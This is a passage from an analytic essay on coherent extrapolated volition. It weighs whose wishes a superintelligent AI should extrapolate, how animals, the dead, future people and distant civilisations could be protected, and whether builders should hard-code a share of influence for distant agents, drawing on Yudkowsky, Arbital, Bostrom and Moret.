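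Phlebas accepted that this would disenfranchise nearly everyone, but called that a drop in the ocean compared with the joy and suffering at stake. The group would also control only the starting process, which might later expand to include everyone. Another argument was that builders who cared about future digital people with no vote would have a reason to prefer a select group if that group would object to harming them and humans in general would not.

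Phlebas argues that Yudkowsky's al-Qaeda test relies on a veil of ignorance that doesn't exist. Phlebas would want al-Qaeda's programmers to extrapolate the volition of all humanity, but didn't feel bound by the same rule and was content to judge that al-Qaeda's favourites are worse than humanity as a whole and that Nobel laureates are better. Phlebas also accuses Yudkowsky of inconsistency, because Yudkowsky had rejected the economist Robin Hanson's use of a veil to argue that people who disagree about a fact should reason as if they didn't know which of them was wrong.

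One commenter replied that programmers really don't know everything about their own morality, whereas Rawls asks people to imagine their ignorance. This is a fair reason to distrust the programmers' choice of the wisest people, but it doesn't show that humanity as a whole would choose better.

Another commenter compared extrapolating only your favourite group's volition to defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. Whether defecting is worthwhile depends on whether other projects are competent enough to finish and whether they reason as you do. Phlebas found this version of the al-Qaeda test more compelling and counted it as a reason to include everyone, provided rival projects were likely to exist when the AI was nearly ready. The commenter replied that several groups were already working towards general AI.

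Others questioned the choice of laureates. The prize rewards scientific achievement, which may have little to do with moral character, and CEV already asks what people would want if they were smarter. A group with similar backgrounds and unusually large egos might also go badly wrong together. One commenter suggested a lottery, which would remove most of the practical difficulty without favouring anyone. A random sample of 10,000 people would usually match humanity's split on a yes-or-no question to within about one percentage point. But a minority making up one in 100,000 people would have only about a 10% chance of having any member in it.

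Yudkowsky had already objected to giving wiser people more weight. If the programmers define wisdom and have the AI search for people who fit, they are "taking over the world by proxy". He also argued that if the best people alive aren't good enough, the AI will have to extrapolate them further, so it might as well extrapolate everyone. This second objection is weaker if extrapolation works imperfectly, because a better starting group might then produce a better result.

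Some commenters argued from self-interest rather than fairness. One would have preferred an AI that extrapolated only that commenter's own wishes, and supported including others only to cooperate with people whose goals were compatible. Another reasoned that each potential ally would want to admit as few others as possible, so the AI would end up extrapolating the wishes of only the builder and everyone who could have stopped the builder, leaving out billions of people.

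### Why the vote stops at living humans

Arbital's entry gives weight to the extrapolated wishes of some people with no power, such as young children, uncontacted tribes and any cryonics patients whom future doctors could revive. It gives moral and practical reasons for including them. Ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the dead, and these people will have to live in the future that the AI creates. Leaving them out might also offend their relatives, and a simple boundary is easier for everyone to accept.

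The entry excludes the dead, even though some of them contributed to the project's ideas and their wishes would probably be less alien than an animal's. The AI can add the physicist Leo Szilard later if a large majority of living people's extrapolated wishes favour including him, and if they don't, he is dead and can't object.

It also leaves out animals. If animals should have a say, humanity's extrapolated wishes will correct the omission, but if they shouldn't, including them at the start could be a permanent mistake. The entry concedes that this argument, like its warning that animals' wishes might be very strange, would equally allow builders to extrapolate only themselves. Its further reason for excluding animals but not other people is that not everybody cares about animals, and the builders want to avoid unfairness and a fight. People who do care about animals can use their own influence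 to protect them.

Yudkowsky had proposed the same order of events in 2004. The AI would begin with living humans, and their extrapolated majority would decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees in the next round. Starting with only humans is safer than it sounds if they turn out to be generous, because they can add voters later. Removing voters could be much harder, since those voters would have a say in their own removal. But if humans didn't care about chimpanzees, the chimpanzees would have no way to appeal. Yudkowsky acknowledges that an extrapolated majority might even vote to exclude a human minority.

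Future people don't get a vote either, although Yudkowsky expects them to vastly outnumber the living and gives their lives great weight. He thinks at least some of the key decisions rightly belong to living people because they carry the "seed complexity" from which later minds will develop. Extrapolation partly makes up for excluding future people, but someone's wiser self may want quite different things than their great-grandchildren will.

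Arbital's entry gives three reasons to exclude intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe or multiverse. Many of them might have wishes as alien as those of an ichneumon wasp, whose young eat other insects alive. Humanity's extrapolated wishes can include them later if that is a good idea. And they aren't here to protest or withdraw their support. The last reason is purely strategic, and it would also justify excluding uncontacted tribes if there were no moral reasons to include them.

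### Protection through people who care

Outsiders can still benefit through the humans who care about them. A commenter on Phlebas's post wrote, "Through me, my dog is included." Another pointed out that if enough people value what others want, a chain of such concern could extend from a small starting group to all of humanity. But a biologist who spends every day with chimpanzees would be disappointed that the chimpanzees had no direct say.

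Arbital's entry argues that vegans wouldn't need to seize control of the AI to protect animals. In Bostrom's parliamentary model, a group can use much of its limited influence on the decision it cares about most. Few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could provide whatever they needed, so a small but determined minority should be able to prevent that harm.

As an invented example, suppose 100 people each have 100 points to spend across all decisions, and five of them are vegans who each spend 40 on protecting animals, for a total of 200. The vegans win if the other 95 people each spend two points on being free to hurt animals, which totals 190, but lose if they each spend three, which totals 285. Either way, each vegan has only 60 points left for everything else they want, while each of the others has 97 or 98.

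Arbital's entry describes this as fair, because people who don't care about animals might object to a rule that automatically protected animals. But protecting outsiders this way uses up their friends' influence, and outsiders with no human friends have no protection unless people would come to care about them after learning more.

Yudkowsky's rules on blocking would help, if they survived the first rewrite. A ban on one cruel practice would need relatively little support because it rules out a narrow range of futures, while a plan to fill a galaxy with happy animals would need far more. CEV can give outsiders kindness without giving them influence, since their own wishes count only as far as humans choose to honour them. A vegan's points, for example, go towards what the vegan thinks is good for chickens.

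This protection could fail altogether. Arbital's entry considers a world in which 90% of people, even after extrapolation, would happily create artificial people and keep them as slaves. They would enjoy this so much that the other 10% couldn't outvote them in the parliamentary model. In that case, the builders' reasons for sharing would no longer hold. Fairness to the 90% would conflict with fairness to the slaves, and the imagined majority had never supported the project anyway. The entry proposes a check in three stages:

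1. The AI extrapolates everyone, as though nobody could veto the result.
2. It extrapolates only the project's contributors, weighted by what they contributed. They can accept or reject the result but can't edit it.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore others' wishes and welfare if they had unchecked power. The contributors vote once more, and a second rejection shuts the AI down.

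People whose ruthless side the AI left out would have little ground for complaint, since that side would have excluded others just as readily. Yudkowsky's earlier, simpler safeguard was a "Last Judge" who would look at the outcome and either approve it or stop the AI, but could not change it. Either check could save the artificial people, but only if the contributors or the judge cared about them.

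Christian Rovner, who questioned Yudkowsky about the 2004 paper, worried that a majority could override what seemed to be inalienable rights. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn about such a right only from someone who believes in it. He feared that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. Arbital's entry argues similarly that if humanity's extrapolated wishes wouldn't include animals, then including them wasn't right in the first place. This follows from a theory on which "right" refers to what people would want after ideal reflection. Anyone who thinks cruelty to animals would be wrong whatever humans concluded has to reject that argument, and can trust CEV to protect animals only as far as they trust humans to be kind.

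## Whether coherent extrapolated volition makes a separate share unnecessary

Builders who trust what humanity would want if it knew more may see no need to write a separate share for distant agents into their AI's goals. If giving those agents influence is right, or would benefit humanity, better-informed people would want it, and the AI would do it on their behalf. If better-informed people wouldn't want it, the builders who favoured it were probably mistaken. Bostrom considered this objection in 2014 and accepted that it may be correct.

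### The redundancy argument

The argument has three steps:

1. If sharing is right, or would benefit humanity, people who knew the relevant facts and had considered the arguments would want to share.
2. An AI that carries out humanity's CEV does what such people would want.
3. The AI will therefore share if it should, and a share that the builders add in advance makes a difference only when they are wrong.

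Suppose a builder thinks there is a 70% chance that humanity ought to give other agents a share, and a 95% chance that extrapolated humanity would judge the question correctly. Then the AI has a 70% chance of doing the right thing if the builder writes in a share, and a 95% chance if the builder leaves the decision to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

The AI would also choose better terms. Builders who want a porous value have to pick a cookie, a catchment area and a weight before they know whether anyone is out there. The AI could investigate first, then decide whom to include, how much weight to give them and how to stop sadists from benefiting. Yudkowsky also wants people's extrapolated wishes to be able to replace CEV with different code, which could even be a system in which distant civilisations had votes.

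One weakness of CEV is that it acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and if the AI does nothing about sharing, humanity keeps everything. Suppose 70% of people would, on reflection, want to give away some galaxies, while the other 30% have values linear in resources and strongly object. The AI might then give nothing away, even though most people would think sharing was right.

The first step is also open to doubt. Its moral half is true by definition on Arbital's theory of what "right" means, but anyone who rejects that theory has to assume that reflection leads people to the moral truth. The prudential half may fail because some bargains are possible only while people are ignorant, though it looks safer than the moral half, since well-informed people ought to know what benefits them.

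### Bargains that knowledge prevents

In his 2024 draft, Bostrom considers leaving decisions about cosmic norms to a later, better-informed humanity. He notes that some prudential reasons for following the norms may depend on kinds of uncertainty that a later humanity might no longer have. A moral being might therefore prefer that we make certain choices while we are still behind a veil of ignorance, when acting in our own interest is closer to what morality requires.

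Fire insurance shows how knowledge can undo a bargain. Suppose 100 homeowners each have a 1% chance of a fire that would do $300,000 of damage, and each agrees to pay $3,000 into a fund. If they learned before paying that exactly one house would burn, and whose, the other 99 homeowners would back out. People who dislike large risks would all have preferred not to find out until they had paid.

CEV gives people this sort of knowledge at the start, since it asks what they would want if they knew more. Builders today don't know whether humanity will be one of the strongest civilisations or one of the weakest, but their extrapolated selves might. If those selves knew that humanity was strong, they would have no self-interested reason to share, just as someone who has already won a coin flip has none to give up half the prize. They might also know what other civilisations had done, in which case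 they would learn nothing about this from their own choice. Sharing could therefore be wise for the builders but unwise for their extrapolated selves, although anyone who would share for moral reasons would still do so.

An updateless AI might avoid the problem, because it would keep a bargain that it would have wanted before it learned how strong humanity was. But builders can't assume that extrapolation would make people updateless. Someone who already knows that a bargain will leave them worse off has no self-interested reason to start honouring it, so the builders would have to make the AI updateless beforehand. Even then, CLR doubts that updateless bargains would work well between civilisations, because nobody starts from complete ignorance. If humanity commits itself because it has a hunch that it will be on the winning side, it can't expect civilisations without that hunch to do the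 same.

CLR tentatively suggests a looser commitment, to honour any earlier commitment that would, on further thought, have been rational to make. Builders could write a similar clause into CEV, requiring the AI to keep any bargain that the builders had good reason to make while they were ignorant. The clause wouldn't name recipients or fix an amount, so it would probably lock in fewer mistakes than a share would. But the builders would still have to add it in advance, so CEV alone would not be enough.

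Arbital's entry includes a rule that, when the project's contributors are going to vote on the result of CEV, the AI deletes any worry about that vote from the people it extrapolates, so that they can't adapt their wishes to influence it. Builders who delete some strategic thoughts and keep others are already deciding which bargains their extrapolated selves can make.

A built-in share can also be worthwhile even if CEV would probably share anyway. Suppose there is a 90% chance that any civilisation's CEV would give the same share without being required to. Humanity then loses something extra from its own built-in share only 10% of the time, and gains something extra from other civilisations' built-in shares only 10% of the time. The expected loss and gain shrink by the same factor, so although less is at stake, the correlation between builders has to be just as strong as before for the share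 to be worthwhile.

### A share that depends on goodwill

If distant agents received influence through CEV, they would have it only because humans, on reflection, happened to favour it. They would be like a tenant with a kind landlord but no lease, who may live as comfortably as a tenant with a lease but cannot refuse to leave.

Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, makes a similar objection on behalf of animals and digital minds. An AI could extrapolate only the wishes of men, or only those of the chief executive of the lab that built it. After ideal reflection, men might care about women's interests as much as their own, but we still wouldn't accept the men-only version if ordinary CEV were available, because women would count only as far as men turned out to care about them. Moret argues that ordinary CEV leaves sentient non-humans in the same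 position.

This is mainly an argument about risk. People tend to care more about those who are close and similar to them, and they already cause animals immense suffering for the sake of taste. Moret therefore expects extrapolated humans to neglect other species more than extrapolated men would neglect women. *Which is better for sentient beings*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more optimistic. It puts the chance that an AI locked in to something like CEV would be good for non-humans above 75%, because concern for sentience is a natural extrapolation of human values. But this optimism is about welfare, and an AI that had no experiences and wanted barren planets left alone would gain nothing from humanity's concern for sentience.

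Moret also questions Arbital's reasons for leaving animals out. The entry warns that their extrapolated wishes might be dangerous, which implies that the choice of whom to extrapolate affects what the AI does. If so, excluding animals will probably lead to worse treatment of them. A defender of CEV could answer that including outsiders is redundant if it is right, because extrapolated humans would choose it anyway, and dangerous only if it is wrong. This answer assumes that extrapolated humans would judge well what outsiders deserve, which Moret doubts.

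Builders can't avoid the question by leaving it to the AI. Moret repeats an argument that they have to decide themselves whose views count, how to identify those views and how to combine them. Yudkowsky likewise accepts that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision".

Moret's own proposal would extrapolate the volition of every sentient being the AI can affect, adding new ones as they come into existence. It wouldn't cover civilisations beyond humanity's reach, because the AI can't make their lives better or worse. Their complaint is that nobody takes their wishes into account, which is less serious than a suffering animal's complaint.

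A share that extrapolated humans couldn't cancel would resemble a right. *Position* (2026), a paper on what AI should aim at, proposes this kind of guarantee for other purposes. The paper calls CEV "volitional all the way down" and adds a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that even extrapolated wishes can't override. An AI that followed CEV alone would deceive people if idealised humans endorsed a benevolent deception, but the floor would prevent this. The paper defends the floor because almost any set of goals needs these things. A share for distant agents would need a different defence, since humans can achieve most of their goals without one.

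Distant agents could not enforce a share of influence built into the AI either, so it would still depend on the builders' goodwill. It would protect the recipients if humanity later changed its mind, as putting a gift in a trust protects its beneficiaries. Whether the recipients had a right to the share depends on the contractualist argument, which only modestly supports giving them influence.

### One more AI of the usual kind

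A builder might think that CEV is fair to distant agents without giving them a separate share of influence, because other civilisations presumably follow their own values too. Bostrom examines a version of this argument in which all existing superintelligences come from humanlike civilisations and together already hold every goal that humans might give an AI. In this version, the goals are also all like "I want nobody to be poor" rather than "I want to be rich", which is indexical because it refers to whoever holds it. The goals of humanity's AI would then come from the same distribution as those of the other superintelligences, which seems fair to them.

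For example, if 700 of 1,000 AIs want happy lives to exist and 300 want great art, a new AI with a 70% chance of wanting happy lives and a 30% chance of wanting great art gives each group a chance proportional to its size of gaining an ally.

Bostrom thinks this argument is on "very shaky ground". The existing superintelligences may not all come from humanlike civilisations, and their norms may reflect power or shared ideals instead of a count of preferences. Indexical goals are a further problem. Suppose each of the thousand AIs has the goal "I want high reward", and humanity builds another whose goal is worded the same way. The new AI wants reward only for itself, so it may do little for the others. The existing AIs might prefer a new AI that wanted them to get high reward.

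CEV is partly indexical, because much of what humans want concerns their own lives, families and descendants. If every civilisation runs its own CEV, each region mostly serves whoever controls it, and civilisations that control nothing may get nothing. Some human wishes are not indexical, such as the wish that nobody anywhere should suffer, and fulfilling these benefits others who share them. Extrapolated humans might also notice any unfairness and correct it, but builders can't claim that CEV is fair simply because everyone follows their own values.

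Humanity might be able to treat other agents fairly without changing its goals much. Bostrom thinks existing superintelligences plausibly care more about how cooperative a new AI is than about what its goals aim at. Its cooperativeness may depend on its decision theory and on how fully limited resources can satisfy its goals. Humans whose main wishes take only a few galaxies would be easy to cooperate with. But an AI that was only willing to trade would still offer nothing to civilisations that died out before they had anything to exchange.

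### Insurance against a failed attempt

The redundancy argument assumes that the AI succeeds in carrying out humanity's CEV. Bostrom developed porous values partly because the attempt might fail. A porous value is one part of what he calls utility diversification, combining several plausible goals in the AI's utility function instead of relying on one.

He compares this to choosing an AI's prior, the probabilities it assigns before it has seen any evidence. Builders could pick a single attractive formula, such as the Solomonoff prior, which favours hypotheses that short computer programs can express. If the universe is uncomputable, so that no program could describe it, this prior may give the true hypothesis a probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise. A mixture of several priors can avoid this. Even if the mixture gives the true hypothesis a probability of only one in a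 thousand, ten observations that are each twice as likely if it is true as if it is false will raise that to slightly more than 50%.

Similarly, if limited resources can largely satisfy human values and the AI controls a vast number of galaxies, it may be more important for the AI to give human values some weight than to exclude all other values. But unlike a poor prior, which evidence can correct, a poor set of values may never be corrected, so an AI that starts out giving human values a thousandth of the weight may do so forever. Diversification therefore protects humans only if a small weight is enough for them.

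Mixing goals can also help people with insatiable values if one thing can satisfy several goals. Bostrom imagines people who value duck-like things but don't know whether that means walking like a duck or quacking like one. If they choose one meaning at random, they have a 50% chance of filling the world with something worthless. An AI that valued both might design something that did both fairly well. He thinks it would be better still for the AI to find out what "duck-like" means. CEV takes that approach to human values, so diversification is again a fallback.

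If an attempt at CEV produced a paperclip maximiser, a share could still give kind distant AIs enough influence to secure a few galaxies for humans, perhaps a hundred on the corrected version of Bostrom's estimate. Suppose CEV has a 50% chance of failing, a share would then have a 1% chance of securing those hundred galaxies, and the share uses up 1% of humanity's hundred billion galaxies if CEV works. The table compares the expected gain and loss as percentages of the value of a complete success.

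| How value grows with the number of galaxies | Expected gain if CEV may fail | Expected loss if CEV may work |
|---|---|---|
| In direct proportion (linear) | Almost nothing | 0.5% |
| With the square root | Less than 0.0001% | 0.25% |
| With the logarithm, where one galaxy or none scores zero | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Towards a maximum, half of which one galaxy provides | 0.5% | Almost nothing |

So the insurance is worthwhile only for people whose values are highly satiable. Someone who valued galaxies in proportion to the square root of their number would be worse off with it.

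The share also works as insurance only if it survives whatever ruins the main goal. It could survive if the builders defined CEV badly but got the rest of the utility function right. It would fail if the AI misread the whole function. If the attempt failed as Yudkowsky would want, with the AI stopping visibly and safely, the builders could try again and wouldn't need the insurance. A few galaxies where things went well would also be little comfort if the AI pursued the exact opposite of what people wanted everywhere else, an accident that Moret discusses as SignFlip.

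### Dilution and locked-in errors

In mixing other values into an AI's goals, Bostrom would exclude any that plausibly contain outright evil. He thinks that if the added values are at worst neutral, humanity risks only "some fractional dilution" of the value of its galaxies. A share of influence may not meet this condition, because the recipients decide how to use it and some of them may want others to suffer. The builders would first need a rule that excludes such wishes.

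Small dilutions can also add up. A builder who gives 1% to distant agents because they may have a claim could reason the same way about animals, the dead and every other group that CEV leaves out. Twenty such shares would take a fifth of the region.

Mistakes would also be hard to undo. Yudkowsky observes that extra rules are often easier to add later than to remove. He also objects that such rules are complicated, rest on guesses, and serve ends that a decent version of CEV could work out how to achieve. A builder who fixed who receives a share and how large it is would face all these problems.

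The builders could let extrapolated humanity cancel the share, but this would protect the recipients only if humanity already favoured sharing. A permanent share would protect them in every case, including those where sharing is a mistake. One compromise is to make the share difficult to cancel, perhaps by requiring 90% of extrapolated humanity to oppose it. Disagreement alone would then not end the share, but humanity could still cancel it if it were an obvious mistake. The builders would also need to keep the share in place when the AI found no coherent answer, because otherwise humans might lose the insurance when they needed it.

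### Whether the builders may give it away

Yudkowsky holds that the programmers of such an AI don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else. If they gave away 1% of a hundred billion galaxies before extrapolating anyone's volition, they would decide what happens to a billion galaxies on behalf of eight billion people. Under Arbital's entry, a project's contributors can't edit the result of CEV, but they can reject it, because fairness doesn't oblige them to run something they would regret building.

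The builders are like an executor, who manages a dead person's estate until the heirs receive it. An executor has to pay the estate's debts first and may insure the house, but can't give the heirs' money to a charity just because the charity is good. Similarly, if humanity owes distant agents a share, the builders may set it aside regardless of what extrapolated humans would prefer. If the share is sensible insurance or a profitable trade, they may arrange it for humanity's benefit. If sharing is merely a nice thing to do, they should leave the decision to humanity. Bostrom's moral claim, as he words it, therefore gives the builders the weakest authority to act alone.

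This comparison assumes that humanity has a right to inherit the galaxies, which Carlsmith doubts. If nobody owns them, builders who reserve some for distant agents aren't giving away human property, but they also have no special right to distribute them. In a similar case from an unsigned comment below Arbital's entry, someone becomes dictator of the world tomorrow and wants not to be a jerk. They could divide everything equally or do nothing, and people could justifiably object to either.

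A separate share could also reduce support for the project. Moret warns that if some decision-makers strongly prefer ordinary CEV, trying to include non-humans could provoke a backlash that leaves them worse off. People who accept equal votes for all humans as a compromise might be even less willing to reserve galaxies for civilisations that nobody has observed.

### Three designs compared

Builders could attempt CEV alone, add a small permanent share to it, or rely entirely on a fallback such as a porous value. The table shows the likely results.

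| Case | CEV alone | CEV plus a small share | Share-based fallback alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEV works and favours sharing | The AI shares on terms that informed humans would choose | The AI shares, but perhaps with the wrong recipients or in the wrong amount | Humans depend on the kindness of distant AIs |
| CEV works and does not favour sharing | Humanity keeps everything, and outsiders get only what humans want for them | Outsiders get the small share, and humans give up that much | Humans depend on the kindness of distant AIs |
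| CEV fails | Humans probably lose everything, unless the AI stops safely | Humans may still get a few galaxies | Humans depend on the kindness of distant AIs |
| Nobody else exists | Humans keep everything if CEV works | The same, if the share lapses when there are no recipients | Humans probably get nothing |

If the builders use only the fallback, they never attempt CEV, so it doesn't matter whether CEV would have worked. This design is better for humans than CEV alone only if distant AIs are more likely to look after humans than the builders are to get CEV right. Someone who puts the chance of such help at 1% should choose the fallback only if they think CEV has less than a 1% chance of working.

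A porous value has no effect if nobody else exists, but the AI could never confirm that the universe is empty beyond the range of any signal. It might therefore keep setting aside resources for trade in proportion to the chance that somebody is there.

For people with highly satiable values, adding a small share to CEV sacrifices little if CEV works and may save them if CEV fails. However, the extra code could cause a failure. In the insurance example, the share added at most half a percentage point to humanity's expected value. If the extra code also raised the chance of failure from 50% to 51%, humans would lose about twice as much as they gained.
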